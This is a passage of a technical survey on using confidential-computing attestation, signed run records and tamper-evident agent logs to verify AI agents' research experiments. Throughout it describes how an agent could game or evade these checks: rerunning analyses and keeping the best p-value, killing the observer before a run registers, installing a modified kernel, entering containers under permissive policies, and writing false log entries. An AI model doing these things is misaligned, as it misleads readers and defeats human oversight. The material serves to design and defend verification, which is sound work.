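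4. A program called the Kata agent, also inside the virtual machine, checks every request from the host against the policy. It rejects a request to start any image that is not on the list.

A reader has to identify the image indirectly, because the chip's report does not include the image's hash. The report's boot measurement identifies the operating system and the Kata agent, and its init-data hash identifies the policy, which names the image. The reader needs both values, because a modified agent could ignore a strict policy.

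A matching init-data hash shows that the policy is the expected one, but someone still has to read the policy to see what it allows. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a component that examines such policies automatically, because the project's own verification service passes only the policy's hash to the rules used to evaluate the evidence.

The policy for a committed experiment should list one image hash rather than admit images by signature. With signatures, the user puts a public key in the measured settings, and the virtual machine accepts any image signed with the matching private key. A researcher who holds the private key could therefore sign 20 versions of the analysis and run them all under the same measured settings. *C8s* recommends signatures for clusters that run many short-lived programs, because listing every hash requires new measured settings each time the list changes. Listing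 the hash is little trouble when the experiment has only one image.

### Releasing the data key

The chain lets readers check a run afterwards, but a custodian of confidential data needs to check the software before it can read the data. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* explains how the project's Trustee services do this. An attestation service checks the chip's report against values that the custodian has approved and writes its findings into a token. A key broker then applies a release rule to the token and, if the rule is satisfied, sends the key over a secure channel into the attested virtual machine.

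The default release rule gives the key to any genuine TEE, regardless of the software inside. An agent could therefore write a program that copies out the whole dataset, run it in a TEE and receive the key. The custodian has to replace this rule with one that requires both the approved boot measurement and the init-data hash from the commitment. The custodian must also run Trustee, because anyone with its administrator key can change the rule.

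Even a strict rule does not limit the number of runs, because its inputs, the name of the requested key and the token, do not include a count of earlier releases. PeQES allows only one run because its enclave then closes the study. With Trustee, the custodian would have to remove the key after the first release or add a counter. Without either safeguard, an agent that operates the cluster could stop any run whose early output looked bad and start another. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists the power to terminate a workload among the risks that Confidential Containers does not cover.

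The broker keeps a log, which can reveal repeated runs. In the example from Confidential Containers' *Features*, a log entry gives the time, the requesting address and the name of the key, but not the requesting image. A custodian who wants readers to be able to count the runs should publish the token for every key release, since the token also contains the chip's evidence.

### One experiment from commitment to signed result

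Suppose a hospital holds the only readable copy of a set of X-ray images, and an agent wants to test whether a new training procedure makes a classifier more accurate on them.

1. **Building the image.** The agent tests its scripts on artificial images. It then builds a container image that holds the training script, the statistical test, every library and a file with the random seed and other settings. The image has the hash 9c1e…
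2. **Writing the policy.** The agent lists the image by its hash in a Kubernetes configuration file, and a tool called genpolicy produces a policy from it. The agent tightens the policy so that nobody can run other commands in the container, then packs it into an init-data file with the hash 47ab…
3. **Committing.** The agent publishes the image, the init-data file and the expected boot measurement, and an independent service timestamps them. The hospital publishes the hash of the dataset.
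4. **Locking the data.** The hospital encrypts the dataset, gives the agent the encrypted copy and puts the key in its own broker. The release rule requires the published boot measurement and the init-data hash 47ab…
5. **Starting the run.** The agent starts the pod on a rented cluster. The chip measures the operating system and records 47ab… in its register. The Kata agent finds 9c1e… on the list and starts the container.
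6. **Releasing the key.** The program requests the key. The broker checks a fresh report from the chip, sends the key and publishes the token. The program decrypts the dataset and confirms its hash.
7. **Signing the result.** The program trains both classifiers, compares them and writes p = 0.03 to a results file. It hashes the dataset, the results file and a nonce from the journal together and asks the chip for a report that contains this hash.

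A reader first verifies the chip's signature and the boot measurement. The reader then hashes the published init-data file, gets 47ab…, and finds in the policy that only image 9c1e… could run. Anyone can open that image and read the scripts. The hash in the final report ties the scripts to the dataset and to p = 0.03. The hospital's list of tokens shows how many times the agent obtained the key.

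The last step also depends on the policy. Confidential Containers warns in its documentation that, by default, pods with different images can produce interchangeable reports, even if different parties operate them. If the verifier did not check the init-data hash, the agent could start another pod with the same operating system, run a program that writes a fake results file, and have the chip sign a report containing that file's hash.

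### How the evidence can fail without a fault in the chip

Replication packages often separate the software from the analysis scripts. An author may use a standard container with Stata installed and mount a folder of scripts from the host at start-up. The image hash then covers Stata but not the scripts, so the author could edit the regression and rerun it with the same image, policy and measurements. Li recommends separating the basic software from each package's scripts, which is safe only if the scripts form an upper layer of the same image.

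Settings can go unchecked in the same way. The restrictive example policy in the project's documentation checks the image but not the command line or the environment variables, so a host could start the approved image with a different random seed. According to early release notes from Confidential Containers, the software did not measure environment variables or check requests to attach folders. Policies can now cover both. Edgeless Systems, a confidential-computing software company, describes policies that fix the images, the environment variables, the attached folders and the requests that the host may make. Authors have to include these restrictions in their policies, and readers have to check that they did.

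The policy must also stop the operator from running commands inside the container. Kubernetes normally lets an administrator run any command there, for example to make repairs. With the default policy, an agent that administers the cluster could wait until the hospital's key had arrived and then run 20 other analyses on the decrypted images. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells users to replace the permissive default and, at a minimum, to block such commands. Some examples in the project's documentation, meant to illustrate network settings, include policies that allow these commands. A user who copied one would get a valid attestation for a container that anyone who controls the host could enter.

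Research scripts also commonly download libraries at the start of a run. The image hash covers the download instruction but not the downloaded file, so an agent that controls the download server can supply a different statistical test each time. Putting everything in the image and cutting the network connection is safer, but readers may be unable to confirm that the connection was cut. The dstack paper points out that Confidential Containers cannot prove cryptographically that a pod was isolated from the network. Isolation may not even be possible for commercial software, because SAS and MATLAB have to verify a license, and Li's team forwarded the licenses into the containers.

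Mutable tags, such as the "latest" label in OpenSAFELY's pipeline files, cause a similar problem before the program starts, because a publisher can point them at a different image. An agent that commits to "analysis:final" has not committed to any particular code, because it can attach that name to new code after every run. A policy that lists hashes prevents this for the finished image, but build recipes also contain tags. If a recipe starts from "nginx:stable", as an example in the project's documentation does, a reader who follows it a year later will probably build an image with a different hash. The author should archive the image or fix every build input by hash.

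The verifier's own software can have this fault too. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the configuration file in Trustee 0.21.0 still uses the "latest" image tag for all three of its services. Two custodians who install the same release a month apart may therefore run different code to judge the evidence. NVIDIA gives the hashes that should replace the tags.

### What runs after launch

Even if the policy, settings and image are all sound, a malformed input can exploit a memory bug and take over the program after launch. Chantasantitam and colleagues pointed out that this does not change the attestation.

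Confidential Containers offers a partial remedy on chips that support it. A program can add entries to an event log while it runs, such as the hash of each data file it opens. The chip folds each entry into a register, so removing one later causes a mismatch between the log and the register. But the program writes these entries itself, so an attacker who controls it can write false ones.

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper from the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, give the task of recording to a separate layer that the program can't alter. EVOLVE, the monitor that Chantasantitam and colleagues built, watches a program's own writes and jumps. EXIA records everything that enters the program from outside, because memory attacks typically begin with an unexpected input. On AMD's chips it works as follows:

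1. The host places an input in memory that it shares with the recording layer.
2. The layer copies the input into memory that the host cannot change and hashes it.
3. It adds this hash to a running value, E_i = H(E_(i−1) ‖ H(x_i)), where x_i is the i-th input.
4. It marks the input as fresh and lets the program read it. The program stops if the mark is missing and clears it after reading, so the host cannot slip in an old input again.
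5. At the end, the verifier calculates the same chain from the inputs it expects and compares the final values.

The layer hashes each input before the program can read it, so an input that takes over the program still leaves its hash in the chain. The final value also depends on the order of the inputs, so it would not match if a host fed a training program the right examples in a different order, which can change the resulting model.

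Recording the inputs added little time in the team's tests. Training two small image classifiers took 0.4% to 5.9% longer, with the smallest increases for large batches. Training a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 took 0.47% longer, although that test ran on an emulated processor. These programs do a lot of calculation on each input, so hashing takes up a small share of their running time. The share would be much larger for a short regression on a large dataset, because hashing took 1.51 milliseconds for every 4 KB on the AMD machine, or about six minutes per gigabyte.

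EXIA also needs a verifier who knows every input. Anyone can get the inputs to a public benchmark, but only the hospital could calculate the expected value for a run on its X-rays. It could publish that value before the run. Programs have to be written or recompiled for EXIA, so an author who has only the compiled versions of Stata or SAS could not run them on it.

The method fits a committed experiment less well than a cloud service because the experiment's author may supply the data and want to deceive the verifier. Huang and colleagues protect a user who sends harmless inputs to an untrusted machine, and they treat a bug triggered by the user's own inputs as a reliability problem. If the author of an experiment commits to a file that exploits a bug in the loading library, the check passes because the file is the one the verifier expects. The recorded hash would still prevent the author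 from later swapping the file for a harmless one, so a reader with access to the file could discover the exploit.

### A run that the author chose

Under Li's scheme, an author could try 20 versions of a regression on an office computer, put only the one with p = 0.03 in the container after the paper is accepted, and submit a valid attestation. The image hash fixes the code only after the author has seen its result, perhaps years after first seeing the data.

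Li does not claim that the scheme prevents this. It is meant to give the same assurance as a data editor, that the submitted code runs and produces the reported output, which Li calls necessary but not sufficient for reliable knowledge. Li also accepts that an attestation cannot show whether the code follows the method described in the paper, and suggests that AI tools could screen for mismatches. Such a tool might detect a p-value typed into the script, but it could not find a regression the author left out.

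The limitation also affects Li's economic argument for the scheme. In Li's model, B is the value of a publication to the author, S is the penalty for getting caught, and ε is the probability that a manipulated package obtains a valid attestation. Manipulation does not pay if

(1 − ε)S ≥ εB

Li takes ε to be almost zero, because forging an attestation would require an attack on the hardware, and concludes that even a tiny penalty would deter manipulation. This holds for an author who changes the numbers after the run, but not for one who picked the best of 20 regressions or deleted inconvenient rows before packing the data. In those cases the attestation is genuine, so ε is 1, and no penalty is large enough to satisfy the inequality.

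For the same reason, Li goes too far in saying that TEEs close the gap for proprietary data. A journal would learn that the code produced the result from a file it cannot see, and that file could contain anything unless the company that supplied the data confirms that the author did not alter them. The company could do so later if the report includes the file's hash, which would give journals more assurance than they get when they grant an exemption.

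Journals could get stronger evidence from the same tools by asking for the commitment earlier. In the hospital example, the agent publishes its image and policy before the hospital releases the key, and the published tokens reveal any further attempts. This works only if the author doesn't already have a readable copy of the data.

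## Binding a model, a benchmark and a score (Attestable Audits)

In the hospital example only the data were secret, but testing a language model often involves two secrets. The developer won't hand over the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the auditor won't hand over the test questions, because the developer could train on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol in which a TEE receives both, runs the test and signs a statement linking the model, the test and the score. The protocol was meant for safety audits, but a research claim that one model beats another on a benchmark needs the same link.

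### Two encrypted uploads and one signed score

The auditor first agrees on the test code and the questions with a regulator. The test then goes as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a fresh pair of keys. It publishes an attestation containing its boot measurements and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation, then encrypt their own files so that only this TEE can decrypt them.
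3. The TEE decrypts the model, the test code and the questions, and runs the test in a sandbox. This stops the test code, or any code that comes with the model, from interfering with the rest of the TEE.
4. The test code returns a single aggregated result, such as an accuracy.
5. The TEE hashes the model and the test files, signs the link between these hashes and the result, publishes everything in a transparency log and shuts down.

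Each owner encrypts directly to the attested machine, whereas in the hospital example a broker sent a key into it. A reader never sees the weights or the questions but can compare their hashes. Two scores with the same test hash came from the same test, and anyone who later obtains the model can check that it is the one that was scored.

The protocol also covers use of the model after the test. A second TEE loads the model, stops if its hash differs from the tested model's, and signs each answer together with the model's hash and score. Readers of a paper could then try the model behind a published result without receiving its weights.

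The text of "Attestable Audits" describes an attestation that covers the result, but the pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the signing function, and publishes the result separately. If a programmer copied the pseudocode exactly, the signature would prove that the model was run on the test, but whoever relayed the result could change it from 51% to 61% without invalidating the signature. Including the result in the signed data would prevent this.

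### A compressed Llama on ordinary processors

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so they had no graphics processor (GPU). They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed (quantized) it to 4 bits per parameter to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers.

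| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

Attestable Audits reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this ratio compares the GPU ($0.12) with an ordinary processor that runs no enclave ($2.61). The enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2, mainly because it needs a larger rented machine, so the full ratio is about 48. At these speeds, the enclave would need about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens and the GPU about eight minutes.

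The enclave did not noticeably lower the accuracy. Without one, the same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6%, and the team attributes this difference to random sampling. The 7.5-point gap to the GPU version comes from the compression and a difference in context length.

This gap matters because a developer whose model is too large for the TEE may submit a compressed version. The protocol lets a TEE compress the model and sign a link between the hashes of the two versions. That link proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but the signed score applies only to the compressed model, and the full one may score higher or lower.

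### What confidential GPUs support and cost in 2026

Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and noted that such GPUs could not yet work in groups. Newer work has made both statements out of date. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) tested the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on all 57 MMLU subjects in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one Nvidia H100. The run took 7.9 minutes with all hashing and attestation, about 2.6% longer than on the same confidential machine without them.

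The performance overhead of the confidential mode itself depends on the workload. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same programs with the mode on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Answering prompts on four GPUs, tuned software | about 1.5% |
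| Answering prompts on eight GPUs, tuned software | about 3% |
| Answering prompts with stock software | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

They traced the losses to two causes. The first is encryption of the command channel, which adds a delay of at least 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. A test program that sent 181 small pieces for every step took 2.4 times as long with protection on, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled the whole step into one submission. This explains why tuning the software removes most of the loss when a model is only answering prompts.

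The second cause is the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which such bundling doesn't remove. GPUs have to combine their results at every training step, so they spend more of their time exchanging data. At the measured performance loss, a week of training on eight GPUs would take about a day longer.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for answering prompts on the newer B300. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be welcome. Still, the reported losses are far smaller than those of a short time ago. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that each training step on four confidential GPUs took on average 8.68 times as long as without protection. For GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, each step took 41.6 times as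 long, and still 3.03 times as long after tuning.

Encryption hardware accounts for at least part of the improvement. According to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 have circuits that encrypt the links between them at close to full speed. The previous generation, the H100 and H200, can also work in groups of eight, but Nvidia left the links between them unencrypted to improve performance. In that mode, the attestation covers the GPUs and the switches that connect them, but a reader has to trust that nobody tampered with the links.

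For Confidential Containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and belong to a single virtual machine. This may be an obstacle for small experiments, because a laboratory with an eight-GPU server can't use two GPUs for an attested run and leave the other six for ordinary work.

Large training runs need more GPUs than one server holds, but Asad and Grunseid did not test several servers together. They also did not measure how long start-up and attestation take. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor, reports that support for existing Grace Blackwell systems, which combine dozens of GPUs in one rack, was announced on 21 October 2026. These systems do not use a confidential virtual machine, and customers must build and secure the operating system and all other software themselves. If a committed pipeline ran on such a rack, readers would have much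 more software to check.

### From one test to a chain of steps

Attestable Audits starts with a finished model. A research claim usually also concerns the procedure and data used to train the model. If one container runs every step, as in the hospital example, one attestation can cover them all. But different organizations may carry out the steps, or a single agent may prepare the data in March and train in May. Each step then produces its own signed record, and the reader has to connect them.

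Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use separate SGX enclaves to describe a dataset, train a model, measure its accuracy and answer individual queries. Each enclave hashes the files it reads and the output it produces, and signs the hashes together. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiableFL*, apply the same idea to federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. They turn the records into a graph. If in(v) is the set of input hashes in record v and out(v) the set of output hashes, then record y follows record x when

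out(x) ∩ in(y) ≠ ∅

In words, at least one file that step x produced is a file that step y read. For the agent's classifier, the records might look like this:

| Step | Input hashes | Code | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | raw images 3f… | cleaning script | training set 7a…, test set c4… |
| Training | training set 7a…, settings 19… | training script | model e8… |
| Evaluation | model e8…, test set c4… | test script | accuracy of 91% |

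A reader can follow the hashes from the accuracy back to the raw images without seeing the images or the model. Valid signatures aren't enough without matching hashes, because each signed record can be true of the files it covers even if the next record covers different ones. If the training record listed 7b… as its input instead of 7a…, the agent trained on some other file, which might contain the test images. If the evaluation record listed a different model hash, the agent could have tested a better model that somebody else trained. A different test hash could mean the test images were easier.

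An unbroken chain can also record the wrong pipeline. If the agent skips the cleaning script and trains directly on the raw images, the hash 3f… connects the training record to the raw data with no gap. Guo and colleagues therefore have the auditor compare the graph with the one that a faithful run would produce, and check each step's code against a list of permitted hashes. For a committed experiment, the plan should fix both the list and the expected graph in advance.

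The raw images have no earlier record to link to, so Duddu and colleagues instead use a certificate in which an outside body, such as the publisher of a standard dataset, vouches for the file's origin or quality.

### What the links cost

Hashing and signing add little to long computations. In Laminator, they added at most 0.32% to training, at most 0.35% to measuring accuracy and between 0.36% and 2.05% to describing a dataset. The overhead for single answers was much higher, between 39% and 3,955%. An attestation took about 30 milliseconds, while the smallest model took less than one millisecond to load and answer. Duddu and colleagues suggest signing answers in batches, or attesting a signing key once and using it for every answer.

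These percentages leave out the slowdown from the enclave, because the comparison programs also ran in enclaves. They come from machines without GPUs. Training a text classifier with only 2 million parameters took two and a half days, so the low percentages don't make SGX practical for training a large model.

The figures for VerifiableFL do include the protected machines. Guo and colleagues trained six models, the largest of them GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on four confidential virtual machines at a time. Throughput fell by less than 12% compared with unprotected training. An auditor's computer needed only 19 seconds to verify the signatures and build the graph for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds of training.

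That prototype is slightly less secure than the design. Guo and colleagues want records to remain trustworthy even if an attacker can read everything in the TEE's memory, so in the design only a separate security processor holds the signing key. This requires changing AMD's firmware, which they could not do, so the prototype uses a virtual security chip instead.

### Large datasets, GPUs and changes after launch

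*Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (Chantasantitam, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, addresses two weaknesses of these systems. PAL\*M extends signed records to GPUs and large datasets, and EVOLVE, the run-time monitor from the first section, detects interference after launch.

Language-model datasets are often too large for memory, so the training program reads records from the disk as it needs them, in random order. Hashing the whole file beforehand isn't safe, because the operator controls the disk and could change a record after the hash. A running chain of hashes like EXIA's would catch this, but nobody could compare its final value, which depends on the order, with a published value for the dataset. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead:

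M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) · h(d₂ ‖ 2) · … · h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, h turns a string into a number, and q is a large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Each record is hashed together with its number, so the operator can't supply record 7 when the program requests record 12 without changing the product.

This convenience has a drawback for committed experiments, because M, unlike EXIA's chain, doesn't reveal the order of the training examples. PAL\*M also hashes the training settings, so a random seed listed there is fixed. But if the program gets its seed from somewhere else, an agent could try 20 different orders, and all 20 runs would have the same M.

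Multiplying costs about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with the record. That is little compared with the work of training but a lot compared with cleaning text:

| Task, reading records from disk | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Preparing 1% of a collection of books | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

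The paper lists the last increase as 38% because it divides the extra time by the longer total. When the dataset fits in memory, one ordinary hash is enough and training takes about 0.01% longer. The prototype used a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave records for multi-machine training to future work.

EVOLVE can also catch a switch between models. If two models share an attested virtual machine, a provider could send benchmark questions to the stronger one while naming the weaker one in the results. EVOLVE ties each output to the model the user requested, so the switch would invalidate the record.

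Each write that the monitor checks takes about half a microsecond, so the slowdown depends on how much a program calculates between writes. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, small neural networks took between 1.2 and 7 times as long to run with the monitor. The largest model occupied 29 megabytes, and none used a GPU. The thesis therefore demonstrates signed records for an 8-billion-parameter model on a GPU and run-time checks for small classifiers on ordinary processors, but not both together.

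### Twenty checkpoints and one published score

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a developer has 20, each of which would answer 55% of MMLU-style questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would average about 59%. Checkpoints from one training run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The developer can also gain by repeating the test on a single checkpoint, since the compressed Llama's scores varied by four points between runs.

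The developer publishes the attestation for the 59% score. The signature is valid, the model hash matches the released checkpoint, and the test hash matches the agreed benchmark. The training record links the checkpoint back to the committed data. Every published statement is true, but the score is about four points too high because the developer selected it.

Adding more links to the chain would not expose this. Guo and colleagues rightly point out that withholding a record creates an inconsistency in the graph, but only if the record covers a step that led to the final model. Nothing in the published chain depends on the tests of the other 19 checkpoints, so omitting them creates no inconsistency.

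The auditor can notice this only if the developer doesn't have the questions. MMLU is public, so the developer can test all 20 checkpoints on its own computers and submit only the winner. The auditor then sees one submission with an accurate result. If the questions are secret, the developer needs the auditor's help for every attempt, because the auditor has to encrypt the questions to each fresh TEE. The auditor can then count the attempts and publish the number next to the score.

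Such a count could use the attestation that each TEE publishes when it starts, before it receives any files. If auditors refused to send questions until that attestation appeared in the transparency log, a start without a result would show that a test had failed or that someone had suppressed its outcome. Schnabl and colleagues don't require this, and their threat model excludes denial-of-service attacks, which would include a host blocking an unflattering result.

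## Signed records of every run and every agent action (K-Veritas)

An auditor can count a researcher's attempts at a secret test, but if the data are public, the count has to come from the researcher's own machine. K-Veritas, a program by Keita and Homan, keeps this count without special hardware. It monitors an experiment as it runs and has an outside server sign the record.

Keita and Homan present the program as a testbed for what they call experiment nonrepudiation. A tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to a specific computation, and the author can't later alter or deny it. They set six requirements for any system of this kind:

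- Passivity: the observer must not change the computation.
- Data blindness: the observer must not expose the dataset, so authors with confidential data can take part.
- Execution-binding: the record links the reported metrics to the run that produced them, and the hardware activity must fit the work claimed.
- Tamper-evidence: changing any field, or one character of the recorded output, invalidates the signature.
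- Author-key separation: the signing key stays with a service that has no stake in the paper's acceptance.
- Independent verifiability: anyone can check the record with a public key, without trusting the author.

### Three commands and a signature

The researcher opens a session with one command, puts "kveritas run" in front of the usual training command, and closes the session with another command.

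1. Before the script starts, K-Veritas hashes the source files.
2. During the run, it copies everything the script prints, picks out the metrics, and samples processor, memory and GPU use.
3. When the run ends, it hashes the source files again and registers the run with the server.
4. When the session closes, it combines the file hashes, output, metrics, hardware samples and software environment into a single SHA-256 hash. It sends only this hash to the server, which signs it.

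The server never receives the code, data or results. This protects confidential work, but it also means that the server can't distinguish the hash of an invented session from that of a real one before signing it.

### One published record

The project's public registry held 43 records in October 2026. One of them, kv:2610.00033v1, covers an independent test of Mamba-370M, a small language model, on two public benchmarks.

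| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Results | 55.6% on LAMBADA, 69.5% on PIQA |
| Hash of the source code | ab9c9a… |
| Hash of the printed output | 419bf0… |
| Hash of the data | 1ca0f6… |
| Source files | 84 tracked, 4 withheld |
| Duration | 5 minutes 15 seconds |
| Hardware activity | 3,136 samples, 374 seconds of processor time, GPU use up to 97% |
| Runs | 1 kept, 0 failed |

A reader can compare the results with the paper and hash the released code and data to see whether they match the record. The four withheld files contain GPU code. The record fixes their contents by hash, but nobody else can read them until they are released.

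The samples, about ten per second, show a machine working hard for five minutes, as expected from such a test. Another record in the registry covers a 1.8-second run with eight samples and no measurable use of the processor or GPU. K-Veritas marks it as having too little telemetry to judge. The signature on that record still fixes the code and the printed numbers, but the hardware samples don't show that the code did any work.

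Keita and Homan also require a hash of the configuration, including random seeds, but the record fields they print don't include a seed. If the seed is in a tracked source file, the source hash covers it. Even then, the record shows only which seed the researcher used. To show that they chose it in advance, the researcher would have to publish a commitment to it before the first run.

Evidence of hardware activity is weak protection against a script that trains a real model for an hour and then prints 95% instead of 91%. Changing the number takes only one extra line of code, which weakens Keita and Homan's reply that anyone who runs a heavy computation to produce chosen numbers is doing most of the work of real research. The signed archive of source files is a better safeguard, because a reader could find that line there unless the author withheld the file.

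### Counting runs

K-Veritas registers every run with the server when it ends, even if it failed or was interrupted, so that discarded runs can be detected. The final report gives the number of runs and the number kept. If an agent ran an analysis 20 times and kept only the run with p = 0.03, the report would show 20 runs and one kept. The agent couldn't remove the other 19 because the server would have already recorded them. Correcting for 20 tests would raise the p-value to 0.6.

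The run count can overstate or understate how many results the researcher had to choose from. Nineteen of the 20 runs may have crashed because of a typo, so it helps to list failures separately. A single script can also try 20 seeds in a loop and print only the best result. K-Veritas would count that as one run, and a reader would have to notice the loop in the source code. The server holds only hashes, so readers also depend on the researcher to disclose the results of discarded runs.

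If the server registers a run only at its end, an agent could watch the output and, if it looked bad, kill the observer or cut the network connection before the run finished. The server would then have no record of the run. Registering the start as well would expose this, since the server would have a start without a matching end.

The agent can also simply run the script without the prefix, and Keita and Homan's records, as they concede, don't cover such runs.

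### Why control of the operating system defeats the observer

An operator who controls the operating system can also falsify the runs that K-Veritas does record. The observer is an ordinary program, so it gets the contents of the training script, the processor time and the GPU's activity from the operating system. A modified kernel (the core of the operating system) could return the committed script when K-Veritas hashes the file and a different script when Python runs it. It could also report an hour of GPU activity on an idle machine. Keeping the signing key on a server doesn't prevent this, because the server would put a valid signature on the false information.

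Keita and Homan accept that no observer of this kind can prevent such tampering, or deception by malicious firmware. They claim only to make fabrication harder. Fabricating a result now takes only a text editor, whereas with K-Veritas it would take real computation or a compromised kernel. This is a substantial obstacle for a student on a shared university cluster, but a much smaller one for an agent that rents its own server, because the agent usually has administrator rights and can install a modified kernel without breaking into anything.

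Keita and Homan name hardware-backed attestation as the next step for K-Veritas. If the observer ran in a confidential virtual machine, the chip could measure the kernel and the observer together, and the server could sign only if the measurement matched a published version.

### Logging an agent's action before it happens

Between runs, a research agent takes actions such as editing files, querying databases and starting other agents. K-Veritas includes a separate log for these actions. For each session, the server signs an opening entry containing the session's identity, its start time and the kinds of action the log must cover. The software then commits an entry for each action of those kinds before it takes effect. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for controlling groups of AI agents, also requires an action's evidence to be in an append-only store before the action can execute.

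Each entry is chained to the one before it:

ℓ_j = H(e_j ‖ ℓ_(j−1))

Here e_j is entry number j, ℓ_j is its link, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. Suppose an agent tries three seeds. With invented, shortened hashes, its log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Session 7; log every experiment | ℓ₀ = a0… |
| e₁ | Run the test with seed 1 | H(e₁ ‖ a0…) = 4c… |
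| e₂ | Run the test with seed 2 | H(e₂ ‖ 4c…) = 91… |
| e₃ | Run the test with seed 3 | H(e₃ ‖ 91…) = d7… |

When the session closes, the server signs d7…. If the agent later deletes e₂ because seed 2 gave a bad result, a verifier who recomputes the chain gets 4c… after the first entry and then H(e₃ ‖ 4c…), say 2e…. This doesn't match the signed d7…, and the agent has no key to sign 2e….

Without the server's signature, deleting the last entry would go unnoticed, because the entries up to 91… still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this weakness by deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the deletions and missed the one at the end. When the recorder also sealed each batch of 100 events, it exposed all ten. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, which is negligible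 compared with almost any agent action.

If a log is signed only at the end of a session, anyone who controls the recorder before then can rebuild the chain from the opening entry, leave out e₂ and submit the shorter version for signing. Bindschaedler and colleagues shorten this period by publishing a hash on a public blockchain after every batch. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Their design protects entries made before an attacker takes over the machine, but they warn that nobody can trust entries written afterwards.

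An entry written before an action can't contain the action's result, so the p-value has to go into a later entry. This helps with counting runs, because the log shows that the agent started the run with seed 2 even if it never records the result.

### Who writes the log

A hash chain protects log entries from later changes, but the entries may be false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log kept by a harness, the software that runs an agent and calls its tools. They then made the harness write false entries during 28 runs, and the chain verified every time. In half of the runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence that the model never wrote.

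Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, left tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. It had refused to carry out those calls, but nothing in the log showed that they were missing.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. In another test, language models and people judged 115 altered logs and the 115 originals. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. People deciding by majority vote in groups of three detected 37% and flagged 10%.

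Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second log, kept by the sandbox that the harness ran in. This log recorded the messages to and from the model and the processes that started. They counted anything missing from the harness's log as an omission and anything found only there as a fabrication. Using rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In a committed experiment, the sandbox's list of processes could show whether an agent that logged three runs had started only three.

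### Complete only for the tools it covers

The entries in an agent's own log, like attestations of single runs, can't show that nothing is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing an agent that ran an analysis but left it out of the log with one that never ran it. Both have the same log, with the same valid signatures and hash chain, so no check that uses only the log can distinguish them.

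A second record can prove that the log is incomplete. In Zhao's constructed example, a signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The second record can prove the log complete only if it covers every route an action could take. *Bounded Agents* describes its audit trail as complete because no action executes without evidence, but this holds only for actions that pass through its gate.

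A complete log of calls to a "run experiment" tool will still miss a run if the agent starts the same script from the command line. Logging the command line too helps only partly, because one command can launch a script that performs 20 analyses. The log would have to record every process, as the sandbox did for Dai and colleagues, or the sandbox would have to block every way of running a script except the logged tool.

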